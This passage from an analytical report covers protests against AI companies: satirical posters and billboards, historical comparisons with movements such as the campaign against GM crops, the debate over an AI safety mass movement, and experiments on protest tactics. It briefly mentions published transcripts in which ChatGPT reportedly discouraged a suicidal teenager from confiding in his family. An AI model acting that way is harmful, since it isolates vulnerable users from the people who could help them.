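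Neither article reports a reply from OpenAI to the posters, only its statements about the lawsuits. The company did respond to another fake in February 2026, when someone spread a supposedly leaked Super Bowl commercial for an OpenAI device. *OpenAI’s supposedly ‘leaked’ Super Bowl ad with ear buds* reports that OpenAI's president called the story "fake news" and a spokesperson called it "totally fake". OpenAI may have left Cullen's posters alone because denying them, unlike denying a product rumour, would have repeated an accusation about dead teenagers that the company was fighting in court.

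### Where the audience comes from

Some passengers saw Cullen's posters in the carriages, and Cullen then posted photographs of them on X and Instagram. Transport for London responded on X, which gave reporters an official reaction to quote. Futurism published an article about the posters, and International Business Times UK drew on it for another, which described commuters as "left stunned" but quoted none of them.

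Each retelling can also introduce mistakes. A news aggregator's summary of Harrison Dupré's article moved the posters to New York.

In June 2026 the comedians Harris Alterman and Dave Ross hung ten posters for invented AI companies in Manhattan subway stations. One, for a company called Cutlery.ai, read "What if forks were spoons?" In Business Insider's *Harris Alterman, Dave Ross Share Story Behind Fake AI Ads on Subway* (2026), they put the cost at about $200 and said they took the posters down as soon as they finished filming. Their video had more than 3 million views on Instagram, TikTok and Facebook when the article was published. InsideHook's *I Gained Agency Over Agentic AI* (2026) reported that by August the stunt's videos had more than 7.5 million views on Instagram and TikTok. A Gothamist report quoted in Art of the Prank's *AI Flourishes Underground in the Subway* attributed 5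 million of those views, and more than 250,000 likes, to a single Instagram reel.

Almost the whole audience came from social media. The posters hung only during filming, so very few passengers can have seen them. The Hustle's *What's up with those weird tech startup ads on the subway?* puts weekday ridership at about 3.3 million, so that is the most who could have seen a poster in a day, even if every rider had walked past one. View counts overstate the number of viewers, since one person can watch a video several times and a platform may count a few seconds as a view. But even with a large allowance for repeat views, the online audience would still be far larger than the subway audience.

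The videos got their first 3 million views before Business Insider's article, and InsideHook describes the profiles in business publications as a result of the videos' success. Roughly 4.5 million more views came after reporters had started writing about the stunt, and the coverage probably helped. Nearly 1,000 people later signed up for an exhibition of the comedians' posters, held that August in a subway newsstand.

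The posters cost $200 and drew 7.5 million views, which works out to less than three cents per thousand views, much cheaper than buying advertising space. That figure is a misleading guide for campaigners because reporters write about the stunts that spread, and nobody counts the fake posters that cleaners remove before anyone shares a photograph. Alterman also made parody for a living and knew how to film it.

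The same sequence worked for an altered advertisement in July 2026. The activist group Everyone Hates Elon rigged a street poster near Meta's London headquarters, in which Kylie Jenner promoted the company's AI glasses, to flash the words "we're always watching". International Business Times UK's *London Bus Stop Poster Brutally Mocks Kylie Jenner and Meta's AI Glasses* (2026) illustrated the story with a picture from the group's Instagram account. The choice of site made for a better story, though most readers probably saw the poster only in pictures.

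Even if most of the audience is online, a poster in a real train gives a local reporter much more to cover than a picture of the same slogan on a blank background, because somebody took a risk in a public place and an authority has to respond. Some satire spreads without a poster. *Viral deepfake ad casts Musk, Bezos, and Altman as corpulent overlords* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a spoof documentary by the Belgian agency AiCandy that went viral in March 2026, in which AI-generated doubles of Musk, Jeff Bezos and Altman power their AI with human sweat.

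### Replacement.AI

The makers of Replacement.AI, a fictitious company, paid for their billboard space. Their first billboard appeared in Times Square in New York in late September 2025, and others soon followed in San Francisco, including one on Lombard Street and two on top of a bar in the Castro district. SFist, a local news site, described the texts. One of the Castro billboards had a drawing of robot arms reaching out from under a child's bed and the words "AI does your daughter's homework. Reads her bedtime stories. Romances her. Deepfakes her." It also said that this was totally legal. The other thanked artists for "donating" their life's work to the company's AI.

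Unlike a flyposted advertisement, a paid billboard gave the site owner no reason to take it down the next day. Paying also let the makers build a fictional company around the joke. Replacement.AI had a website with the greeting "Humans no longer necessary," a chief executive known only as Dan, a director who had discovered that she loved firing people, and a children's chatbot called HUMBERT, after the predatory narrator of the novel *Lolita*.

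Some of the website's material was real, including the testimonial at the top, Altman's remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The Decoder, a news site about AI, noted that the website also quoted other AI executives. Genuine quotations are harder to dismiss than invented slogans, and mixing the two leaves readers unsure which lines are jokes.

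The billboards spread much as the posters did. Landymore's *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard* used a photograph that an X user had posted, and Hoodline (2025) described a flood of screenshots on X and Instagram. Drivers and pedestrians in San Francisco could see the billboards for weeks, so a larger share of this campaign's audience probably saw the ads in person than with the comedians' posters.

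The satirical website asked visitors to press their representatives for stricter regulation and gave them an automatically filled-in form for doing so. Gazetteer SF reported that the form was about "the issue of unsafe AI development", and its reporter was disappointed that such an elaborate campaign led to a form letter. Yet the form gave visitors something to do within a minute, while Cullen's QR code led only to information and the comedians' posters made no request. The number of letters visitors sent would be better evidence of political pressure than screenshots.

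It is uncertain who paid for the billboards. SFist could not identify the makers, and The Decoder reported that they kept their identities hidden. KRON4, a San Francisco television station, spoke to someone who claimed to be the company's unpaid intern. This person gave the same name as the communications director of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The match suggests a connection, but the "intern" was speaking in character, so the name doesn't establish who paid for the billboards.

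The institute has funded 30 AI safety content projects by other people since it launched a digital media accelerator in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This makes its involvement plausible but doesn't prove it. Whether it was involved matters because a reader might judge the same billboard differently if it came from a well-funded organisation with a legislative programme rather than from two broke comedians.

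### The defaced Friend advertisements

In 2025 New York subway passengers wrote on dozens of real advertisements for Friend, a company that sells an AI companion worn as a pendant. They did this across the city's five boroughs without an organiser. Friend spent more than $1 million on the subway advertising. One passenger wrote "Go make real friends" and called the device surveillance. Another wrote that AI would not care if the reader lived or died.

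Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann, welcomed the graffiti. He told the trade magazine Adweek that he knew New Yorkers hated AI and had left a lot of white space on the posters so that people would comment on it, and he found the response "artistically validating". He told Fortune (2025), "I purchased the zeitgeist." Outfront, an outdoor-advertising company, recounted this on its blog as a success story. The company has an obvious interest in concluding that even hated posters work, and Schiffmann may have been making the best of a bad reception. But if he was telling the truth, the people who defaced his posters were helping him market Friend.

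Subvertising can therefore publicise the company it attacks. The risk is greatest when the target is a little-known start-up such as Friend, which needed people to know that it existed. OpenAI gains little from another poster with its name on it, since ChatGPT already had more than 900 million weekly users when Cullen's went up.

The attention may still hurt a company later. In NPR's *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026), a report on technology companies' cryptic advertising, an interviewee named Wallach argued that people remember negative branding for a long time and associate it with the brand. The start-ups told NPR that they understood this and thought the gains were worth it. Sales figures from before and after the graffiti could help settle who was right about Friend, but a full count of the articles could not, because the same article could attract one customer and put off another.

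### Real advertisements that look like satire

Some AI companies' own advertisements leave satirists little to exaggerate. Artisan, a San Francisco start-up, advertised its AI sales agent, Ava, with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". According to Government Technology's *Who is behind the 'Stop Hiring Humans' billboards in San Francisco?*, the company says that Ava needs no human input and costs 96% less than a person in the same job. Creative Bloq's *'Anti-human' pro-AI billboards spark public outrage (but that's the point)* described the billboards as so provocative that they "bordered on parody" and suggested that they were meant to cause outrage.

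Artisan's chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, said the slogan was mostly for attention, and the company was itself hiring. International Business Times UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities* reported that it had 35 employees and was looking for another 22. The campaign also brought death threats. So Artisan didn't mean its slogan literally, while the fake company Replacement.AI was making a serious point about the same idea, but a pedestrian couldn't have known this from their billboards.

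Hoodline reported that many people at first took Replacement.AI for a real start-up and its billboards for a serious pitch, until others pointed out the exaggeration. These readers missed the joke but may have absorbed the message anyway. Someone who believes that a company is boasting about replacing people will probably be angry about AI companies, as the makers wanted. This becomes a problem if that person later feels tricked, or never learns the truth and directs the anger at a firm that doesn't exist.

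Subvertisers can also face the opposite problem, when people doubt that a real poster existed. Cullen's photographs were valuable because they recorded something he had done. Now that anyone can generate a convincing picture of a poster in a train, a photograph alone is weaker evidence that the poster existed. Transport for London's statement helped Cullen, since the authority was unlikely to promise to remove posters that weren't there.

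### Paid advertising under the campaigner's own name

Campaigners can avoid this confusion by buying space and signing their work. The practice is common on the Tube. *Who's paying for all the anti-factory farming tube ads?* (Kersley, 2026) found that government, political and social campaigns are the second-biggest category of advertising there. The article is about Project Slingshot, whose posters contrast the food industry's claims with pictures of gassed pigs and injured chickens. The images are as harsh as any of Cullen's, but each poster has the group's logo at the bottom. The posters had been up since the spring when Kersley wrote about them in October.

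A signed advertisement stays up for as long as the campaigner pays for it, but readers who can see that it is an argument may discount or ignore it. A fake briefly avoids this because readers don't yet recognise it as an argument. A signature also may not reveal who funds a campaign. Kersley had to investigate before he could report that American philanthropic funds with links to Silicon Valley were paying for Project Slingshot.

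At about the same time as Replacement.AI's campaign, San Francisco also had a signed campaign for "responsible" AI. Its billboards promoted four principles, including that AI should never erase people and that its gains should be shared. Broke-Ass Stuart, a local culture site, covered the two campaigns side by side. The signed campaign's spokesman, Strum, wanted to train people to use AI tools and thought the technology would help small businesses compete. So a billboard that criticises how some companies use AI may come from someone who wants more people to use it.

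AI companies also advertise against each other. Anthropic's commercials for the Super Bowl in February 2026 mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Like subvertising, they made fun of another company's product, but Anthropic ran them under its own name, paid for the airtime and wanted viewers to use its own chatbot, Claude. The commercials were about commercial influence on chatbots' answers, so they gave viewers who found them persuasive a reason to switch chatbots but no particular reason to worry about extinction or to want frontier AI to slow down.

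### Present harms and extinction

Most of these campaigns drew attention to present harms. Cullen's posters were about teenage suicide and chatbots in schools. The altered Meta poster and some of the graffiti on Friend's advertisements were about surveillance, although other passengers objected to the idea of artificial friendship. AiCandy's video and the reaction to Artisan were about jobs. Alterman and Ross were mainly making fun of jargon, and their posters did not name any danger. Alterman told Business Insider he was "constantly inundated" with technology advertisements that made no sense to him.

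Replacement.AI covered the widest range of issues. Its billboards dealt with deepfakes, children and artists' pay, and its name referred to jobs. On X, the fictitious company joked that it had made users "pinky promise" not to build bioweapons with its model. Its website included Altman's remark about the end of the world, so the campaign used present harms to attract people in the street and introduced catastrophe to those curious enough to visit the site.

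There are good reasons to put present harms before existential risk. Many passers-by have used ChatGPT or worry about their jobs, and they need no explanation of why a chatbot shouldn't encourage a teenager's despair. An argument about losing control of future systems takes longer than the few seconds people give a billboard. Organisations concerned with extinction seem to take a similar approach to video. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the videos they back often leave out the direst forecasts and focus on how fast AI is improving, or on existing systems behaving unexpectedly. It would take experiments and polls, rather than a poster's popularity, to show whether concern about present harms then spreads to existential risk.

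### Deception, law and fairness

The most obvious complaint about fake advertisements is that they deceive people. Subvertisers reply that the deception is brief and that the joke depends on its ending. This is a good defence when a passenger reads Cullen's whole poster, but a weaker one when somebody sees a cropped photograph of it online. The fake Conservative Party poster that Full Fact debunked spread widely among people who thought it was real.

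The confusion can also harm someone other than the target. When posters accusing Barclays of financing genocide appeared in a Tube carriage, social media users claimed that Transport for London and the mayor, Sadiq Khan, had approved them. Full Fact's *‘Boycott Barclays’ posters on London Underground are unauthorised* explained that neither had. In New York, Alterman and Ross discovered that Wireflow, a name they thought they had invented, belonged to a real AI company that had done nothing to deserve the parody. Its name now appeared under the slogan "You pay us, we pay you." The two comedians treated the coincidence as proof of how accurate their parody was.

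Legal objections to fake advertisements concern their use of company logos and the walls they are posted on. Trade mark law is mainly meant to stop traders from confusing customers about who made a product. In Britain, an owner generally has to show that someone used the mark in the course of trade, and a protest poster that sells nothing may not count. British copyright law also has an exception for parody. These defences are weaker if the artist makes money, for example by selling merchandise with a company's logo on it. Alterman and Ross sold T-shirts, but apart from Wireflow they mostly parodied a style rather than a particular brand.

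A parody defence doesn't give anyone the right to put posters on someone else's property. Transport for London's statement about Cullen's posters was about permission and did not mention their content. Subvertisers can reply that permission costs money. According to The Hustle, a four-week, system-wide advertising purchase on New York's subway costs $5,000 to $60,000, which an AI start-up can afford more easily than an artist. An advertising contractor might also refuse a poster that accuses a large company of causing deaths. But satirists sometimes get permission. Replacement.AI rented its billboards, and the comedians' August exhibition was in a newsstand whose owner had a licence under a scheme for filling vacant units.

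Satire may still be unfair even when the artist has permission and everyone gets the joke. Cullen's poster states as fact that ChatGPT "tells teenagers to kill themselves". Harrison Dupré describes the chatbot discouraging Raine from confiding in his family, and worse, in the published transcripts, but OpenAI disputes that it is responsible for his death. The poster omits that dispute and doesn't indicate how common such conversations are among hundreds of millions of users, so a parent could conclude that the chatbot routinely does this.

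Cullen's defenders could answer that real advertising simplifies too, and that OpenAI doesn't mention the lawsuits when it promotes ChatGPT to schools. A rare harm can still deserve a warning if it is fatal and the people at risk are children. The QR code also let readers look into the cases themselves, though this defense is stronger for passengers in the carriage than for the larger online audience, who saw the poster in a feed and had to stop scrolling to follow the code.

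## Lessons drawn from earlier protest movements

Protests against AI companies began only three years ago, so it is too early to tell whether they will change much. Campaigners and researchers have therefore turned to older movements, which have had time to succeed or fail. A past case can prove that something is possible, such as a small group of activists helping to stop a profitable technology, and it can suggest what made it possible. It can't show how likely success is, because people mostly remember and study the movements that won, and a fair estimate would have to count the forgotten failures too.

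*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates the influence of protests in six cases of technological restraint, measured as the number of percentage points by which they raised the probability of the outcome. It gives 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, 10 to 30 for Germany's exit from nuclear power, and 1 to 15 for Sweden's turn away from nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Harrison first calculated influence by subtracting the probability without protests from 100%, but corrected this after a reader objected that a ban may happen without having been certain to happen. The ranges are still educated guesses, because Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case.

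Other readers questioned the choice of cases. One pointed out that hindsight can hide successes, because people assume that an abandoned technology was always doomed. Another thought AI was more like the railways, too important to national competitiveness for protesters to stop. Harrison replied that earlier industries had also had a lot to lose, citing Germany's 2010 decision to extend the lifetimes of its nuclear plants. The extension would have brought energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit, but the government reversed it. A third reader noted that countries were already using most of these technologies when they turned against them, which may be too late with an AI system capable of causing human extinction.

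### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Harrison studied the campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in more depth, reading for 70 to 80 hours and surveying six historians. Harrison disclosed having taken part in several AI protests. GM crops seemed a useful comparison because powerful companies expected large profits from them and, as with AI, no disaster on the scale of a nuclear meltdown had turned the public against them.

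Campaigners began questioning the safety of GM crops in the 1980s, when most Europeans had never heard of them. Opposition grew quickly after 1996, and by 1999 it had risen from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. In 1997 many European governments banned GM crops that the EU had approved. Friends of the Earth pressured supermarkets with leaflets and a media campaign, and between March 1998 and the spring of 1999 the major chains removed GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which in practice stopped approvals across the EU. Harrison dates this moratorium from 1999 to 2002, but its effects lasted much longer. By 2018 European farmers were growing less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

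The protests against genetically modified (GM) crops were small, and Harrison found none in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the biggest GM company, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. Some activists destroyed experimental crops, often secretly, to make field trials more expensive. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security, and the number of trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison advises AI campaigners not to sabotage the supply of computer chips, the nearest equivalent to destroying crops, because doing so would put off new supporters and invite a crackdown without changing what the companies do.

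Harrison attributes much of the change in opinion about GM crops to trigger events, the activist Bill Moyer's term for shocking, highly publicised incidents that make people see a problem. The mad cow disease crisis broke in March 1996, the same month that GM crops arrived in Europe, and news of Dolly the cloned sheep followed in February 1997. Newspapers then wrote far more about GM crops, and more critically, although neither event had anything to do with the safety of GM food. Harrison thinks the tone of the articles mattered more than their number. Campaigners who had been organising for years were ready to use the moment. How much opinion would have changed without them, after such a big food scare, is a matter of judgement.

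The campaigners against GM crops also had allies in government, with Green parties in the governing coalitions of France and Germany. National governments could set their own rules on GM crops, so the campaigners didn't have to win everywhere. A few strict governments could ban crops at home and block approvals for the whole EU. In 2023 Harrison could find no governing party that wanted a pause in AI development, and considered this the main obstacle. The political structure is also less helpful to AI campaigners, because the EU's AI Act leaves member states little room to impose stricter rules on frontier AI, and a developer that dislikes California's rules can move to Texas.

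Consumer pressure also worked better on food companies than it is likely to work on AI developers. Shoppers gained little from GM food, so a supermarket lost little by dropping it. Many people like using chatbots, often without paying, and developers will accept years of losses in the hope of later profits. OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022. Harrison therefore doubted that a consumer campaign could stop AI development, but thought public pressure might change particular policies. In 2018, for example, Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, after 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. That pressure came from employees rather than customers, though, and a boycott like QuitGPT's may only move customers from one frontier developer to another. Anthropic's stock market listing may make it more sensitive to bad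 publicity, but its investors bought the shares despite the warnings in its filing.

Harrison did find some favourable conditions. Polls in 2023 already showed widespread worry about human extinction and majority support for a pause. AI companies also seemed to be spending no more on lobbying than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s, but that advantage has gone. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. By the spring of 2026, a single pro-AI network of election funds, Leading the Future, claimed to have raised the same amount, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Political allies are still scarce, although Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk, in February 2026.

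The comparison with GM crops is awkward because scientists broadly agree that the crops are safe. When a reader raised this, Harrison agreed that Europe had regulated them too strictly, but considers the concerns about AI better founded. Still, if the best example of a successful campaign against a technology helped persuade Europeans of something mostly untrue, public pressure can't be relied on to produce good policy.

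### Climate protest and Insulate Britain

Campaigners most often draw comparisons with the climate movement. The writer Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that people in 1970 should have responded to climate change with activism, even without a full plan to solve it, and that AI safety advocates should learn from climate activists' "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, drew a more cautious comparison in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence. It listed five ingredients of a successful movement: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. Climate campaigners spent decades building support before Greta Thunberg's solitary protest in 2018 grew into a worldwide school strike.

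In June 2025 Social Change Lab thought AI safety lacked most of these ingredients, since people were more infatuated with chatbots than afraid of them, no single event had shocked the public, and the movement had no figure like Greta Thunberg. The list describes past movements reasonably well but is a poor way to predict the next one, because after any failure someone can find a missing ingredient.

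In 2021, members of Insulate Britain blocked major roads, including the M25 motorway around London, to demand that the government insulate all social housing by 2025 and all homes by 2030. Most people disliked the tactic, but it got the demands into national newspapers. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab credits the roadblocks with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Disruption attracts the press most reliably when it is new, according to the University of Bristol's *Insulate Britain*, which notes that Extinction Rebellion had seen diminishing returns from repeatedly occupying central London.

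Insulate Britain announced in February 2022 that it had failed. That November, the government promised £1 billion for a home insulation scheme. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* presents this as a result of the protests. The fund pays for disruptive climate activism and has also given money to Social Change Lab, so neither organization is a neutral judge.

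Energy prices are an obvious alternative explanation for government spending on insulation, since voters' heating bills gave the government good reason to spend the money even without the motorway protests. The day after Insulate Britain admitted failure, Earthbound Report's *What can we learn from Insulate Britain?* (2022) observed that the cost of living was all over the news and the need for insulation had never been more obvious. The protests also came too late to explain the heating strategy the government published in October 2021, because officials had already been working on it for two years, according to The Independent's *Could the policing bill stifle Insulate Britain and other disruptive climate protests?*. The protests may still have helped make insulation the answer that came to mind when prices rose.

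Even if Rogers is right, insulation is a much easier demand to meet than a pause in AI development. Insulation costs the state some money and saves households money, while a pause would threaten the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies.

### Abolition and the problem of time

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK finds more hope in the British campaign against slavery. He told Transformer that slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to abolish, "and yet they did it anyway". The abolitionists combined growing public support with pressure on lawmakers, which is roughly what PauseAI wants to do.

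Abolition was slow in Britain. Campaigners formed the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787, Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and full abolition took another three decades. If PauseAI, founded in 2023, also took 20 years to win its first major law, that law would pass in 2043. Many of its members think dangerous AI could arrive well before then. Abolitionists could also describe cruelty that was already happening, and some had been slaves themselves. Nobody can give similar testimony about human extinction, so in this respect abolition is a better comparison for campaigns about AI's present harms.

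Climate activism raises the concern that protest may work too slowly to address AI risk. *The current AI strategic landscape*, written by someone who has campaigned for lower emissions, calls that struggle slow going at best and doubts that there is time for another like it. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent a career on climate change, warns that people working on AI safety may have less time to learn from their mistakes. The GM campaign looks much faster when counted from 1996, since European policy changed within about three years, but activists had already been organising in the 1980s. PauseAI's organisers take this as a reason to build local groups now, so that they can act quickly when a trigger event comes.

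### The case for a mass movement

These comparisons feed a dispute among people who worry about existential risk over whether to keep working mainly as insiders or to build a mass movement. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, written for Social Change Lab, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) found that civic groups working on AI safety were few, concentrated in richer countries, and divided between those focused on present harms and those focused on extinction. These groups received less than 0.1% of global AI funding. The researchers wanted the groups to coordinate better and funders to support public mobilisation outside a few central organisations.

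Supporters of this view point out that insiders' victories have been fragile. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included transparency rules for developers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had championed, but a later amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Rose (2025), in *AI's War On Truth*, recalls that more than a thousand experts also called publicly for a pause twice in 2023 and failed both times. Rose, a campaign strategist whose main concern is the falsehoods that chatbots produce, expects a third attempt to fail unless civil society groups can focus wider public concern.

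PauseAI's organisers attribute these failures to politicians' incentives. An expert may convince a lawmaker that the danger is real, but if no voters raise the subject and the industry lobbies hard, the lawmaker has little reason to act. The organisers say one member of the European Parliament agreed with them and said she needed more public support. The argument is plausible, but the reversals don't prove it, because a new president can revoke a predecessor's order even if a large movement campaigned for it.

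### The case against

Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that building such a movement would probably do more harm than good. He thinks that a movement needs a simple demand and that its supporters often treat changing it as betrayal, whereas good AI policy has to change with the technology. He wrote that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would already be unworkable. Stop AI's demand to destroy models at that level would now cover almost every chatbot people use.

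Leicht also thinks the movement has no visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the count to decide when to move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction has fallen. He expects supporters to turn to causes with more obvious results, such as jobs, the environment or hostility to technology companies. The movement would then be taken over by people focused on these causes, and politicians could satisfy it with laws that did nothing about existential risk.

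Leicht also worries that protests could damage the reputation of AI safety. Few people know the arguments about existential risk, so they may first hear them from a protest, and opponents will blame everyone in AI safety for the movement's worst moments. Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate, but he thinks shared funders would make that unlikely. Funding could also discredit genuine support. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht believes they did so because the opposition looked spontaneous. If safety funders had organised it, the industry could have called it astroturf (a fake grassroots campaign). He would prefer separate groups with narrower causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

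Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will pass AI laws whatever safety advocates do, that organised groups will shape those laws, and that the laws will leave out the advocates' concerns if they stay out of politics. Transformer adds that extinction ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so the issue may need a coalition to reach the agenda at all. Leicht can answer that a coalition will trade away its least popular item first. But he admits that insiders are bad at explaining the risk to everyone else, and says he has no solution.

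The protests so far offer some support to each side. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the London march of February 2026 a success in bringing together the "historically opposed" camps of AI ethics and AI safety. But marching together for an afternoon is easy, and capture would become a danger only when the camps had to choose which demand to give up. The protesters' shift from demanding a pause to demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement counts against Leicht's claim that movements can't update their demands, though a hundred well-informed people can do so more easily than a hundred thousand.

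### Weak arguments and party politics

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that a broad alliance would fill with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and cites the dispute over how much water data centres use. Rogers thinks experts underestimate the public's ability to grasp complex subjects. The GM campaign supports Nguyen's concern, since it succeeded despite the scientific evidence against it. But insiders can also go wrong, as a commenter on *Richard Ngo's Shortform* pointed out: quiet technical work might progress too slowly, or even speed up the race by drawing talented people into building more powerful systems.

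AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* argues that becoming a partisan cause made American environmental laws harder to pass and caused government policy to swing from one president to the next, without making environmentalism more popular. It argues that the movement could have stayed bipartisan if it had made different choices and alliances. PauseAI's American branch wants to avoid the same outcome "at all costs", but the most available allies may make that difficult. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests approaching unions, churches and No Kings, the protest movement against Trump. No Kings could bring large crowds, but it could also drive away conservatives like Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who helped to defeat the ban on state AI laws.

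A movement can be combined with inside work. HIC, a grassroots group focused on AI safeguards, appointed Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate organisation 350.org, as its director in August 2026. HIC says grassroots pressure is not enough without policy work, technical expertise and diplomacy. Leicht's objection still applies to this arrangement, because he thinks the movement would damage the experts' reputation.

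### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Experiments can test whether a radical AI group lowers support for moderate ones. Evidence from other causes is mixed, although Social Change Lab found no loss of support in its surveys during the Just Stop Oil protests of 2022. To test Leicht's point about astroturf, researchers could show legislators' staff identical letters from voters, tell half the staff that a safety funder had organised the letters, and compare how seriously the two groups took them. Repeated polls would show whether Democrats and Republicans were moving apart on AI. A coalition's record would show capture if the coalition began by demanding action on extinction and later supported only bills about jobs or data centres.

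Other parts of the dispute are harder to resolve. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years may reasonably take risks that someone with a twenty-year forecast would reject, and studying past protests can't show whose forecast is right. Some people also believe on principle that the public should have a say over AI, even if it chooses badly.

Social Change Lab proposed a more systematic use of history in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding application. It planned to compare movements about nuclear technology, GM crops and biotechnology using qualitative comparative analysis. Researchers using this method record the conditions present in each case, such as a trigger event or allies in government, and look for combinations associated with success. However, the application describes its cases as movements that "successfully mobilized". To learn which conditions made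 the difference, the researchers would also have to include campaigns that had a trigger event or powerful allies but failed to mobilise people.

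## Experiments on how protest tactics affect support

Leicht expects radical protesters to damage the reputation of everyone in AI safety, while Chapman thought BUGA UP's graffiti had helped the moderates in Australia. Experiments can test such claims on a small scale.

Experiments on protest tactics usually assign participants at random to read news reports that describe the same cause but different tactics, such as a peaceful march or a road blockade. Good experiments ask separately about the group, its cause, and the participant's own willingness to join a protest, sign a petition or give money. A participant may dislike protesters who glue themselves to a road but still agree with them about oil, and may agree with them without being willing to join a protest.

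The experiments described here used protests about animals, climate change, abortion and American politics, not AI. Their results may therefore not apply to AI campaigns, and some are less likely to apply than others.

### The activist's dilemma

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported six experiments, which had 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology website Psyciencia. It defined extreme protests as those that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In all six, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. This held for protests by animal rights activists, opponents of Donald Trump and opponents of abortion, and participants' politics made little difference. In five of the six, more extreme tactics also reduced support for the movement's central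 cause.

An early draft of the research indicates the size of the effect. Participants read about a fictional animal rights group, Free the Vulnerable, that marched peacefully, broke the law (for example, by breaking into an animal-testing facility) or went further still. Average support was 3.07 for the peaceful version, 2.60 for the lawbreaking version and 2.62 for the most extreme version, so support fell only between lawful and unlawful protest. Participants' sense of having something in common with the group fell at each step, from 2.70 to 2.48 to 2.28.

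Feinberg and colleagues think extreme protest actions reduce support because they make people identify less with the movement. In three of their experiments, they measured each step of this explanation. People judged the extreme actions to be immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and so supported it less.

The dilemma is that the same tactics can win publicity and pressure institutions. That claim comes from earlier research, because participants in these experiments read about the protest whether or not it would have made the news. Many activists may not see a dilemma. The activists studied in the early draft were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support.

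### Support for the group and support for the cause

More recent climate experiments have mostly found the same loss of support for the group, but no loss of support for the cause. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, had 1,698 people in Germany read about an invented protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. Activists demonstrated in a park beside the ministry in one version and blocked the adjacent street in another. In the third, they blocked the street and a driver tried to pull one of them away from the others. Setting all three versions beside the ministry improved the comparison, because road blockades and ordinary demonstrations usually differ in location, numbers and bystanders as well as in whether they stop traffic.

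On a scale from 1 to 11, support for the action averaged 8.0 for the demonstration in the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the angry driver. The difference between the two blockades was not statistically significant, so the activists got no measurable sympathy for being attacked. Support for their demands, feelings about other climate activists and voting intentions were about the same in all three versions.

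The participants came from social media and an email list, and were two-thirds male and more left-wing than Germans in general. The results were much the same among conservative voters and regular drivers, which makes the skewed sample less of a problem. A bigger problem is that Germans had already seen a lot of news about road blockades. Of those who read about the park, 23% later said that the activists had blocked a street. One short invented article may do little to change opinions that people formed over months of news coverage.

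Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found a similar pattern among 2,856 Americans. Participants supported activists much less after reading about civil disobedience that ended in arrests than after reading about a legal march, but their views on offshore drilling, which the activists wanted to stop, hardly differed. Having an environmental scientist endorse or join the protest didn't increase support for the activists or their policy, but it didn't damage trust in environmental scientists either.

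Disruption may even help a cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. They thought worse of the disruptive activists. But in the British experiment, which asked more detailed questions, those who read about the blockade also became more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it than those who read about the rally.

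Nylund suggested that so many people now recognise climate change as urgent that disliking some activists doesn't weaken their support for action. If he is right, the result may not apply to causes with less established support. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reported that disruptive animal rights protests could worsen attitudes towards animals in the short term and make people less willing to help. Separate research by the group suggested that this backlash did not last. In how established its support is, existential risk from AI is probably closer to animal rights than to climate change, since few people know the arguments about it.

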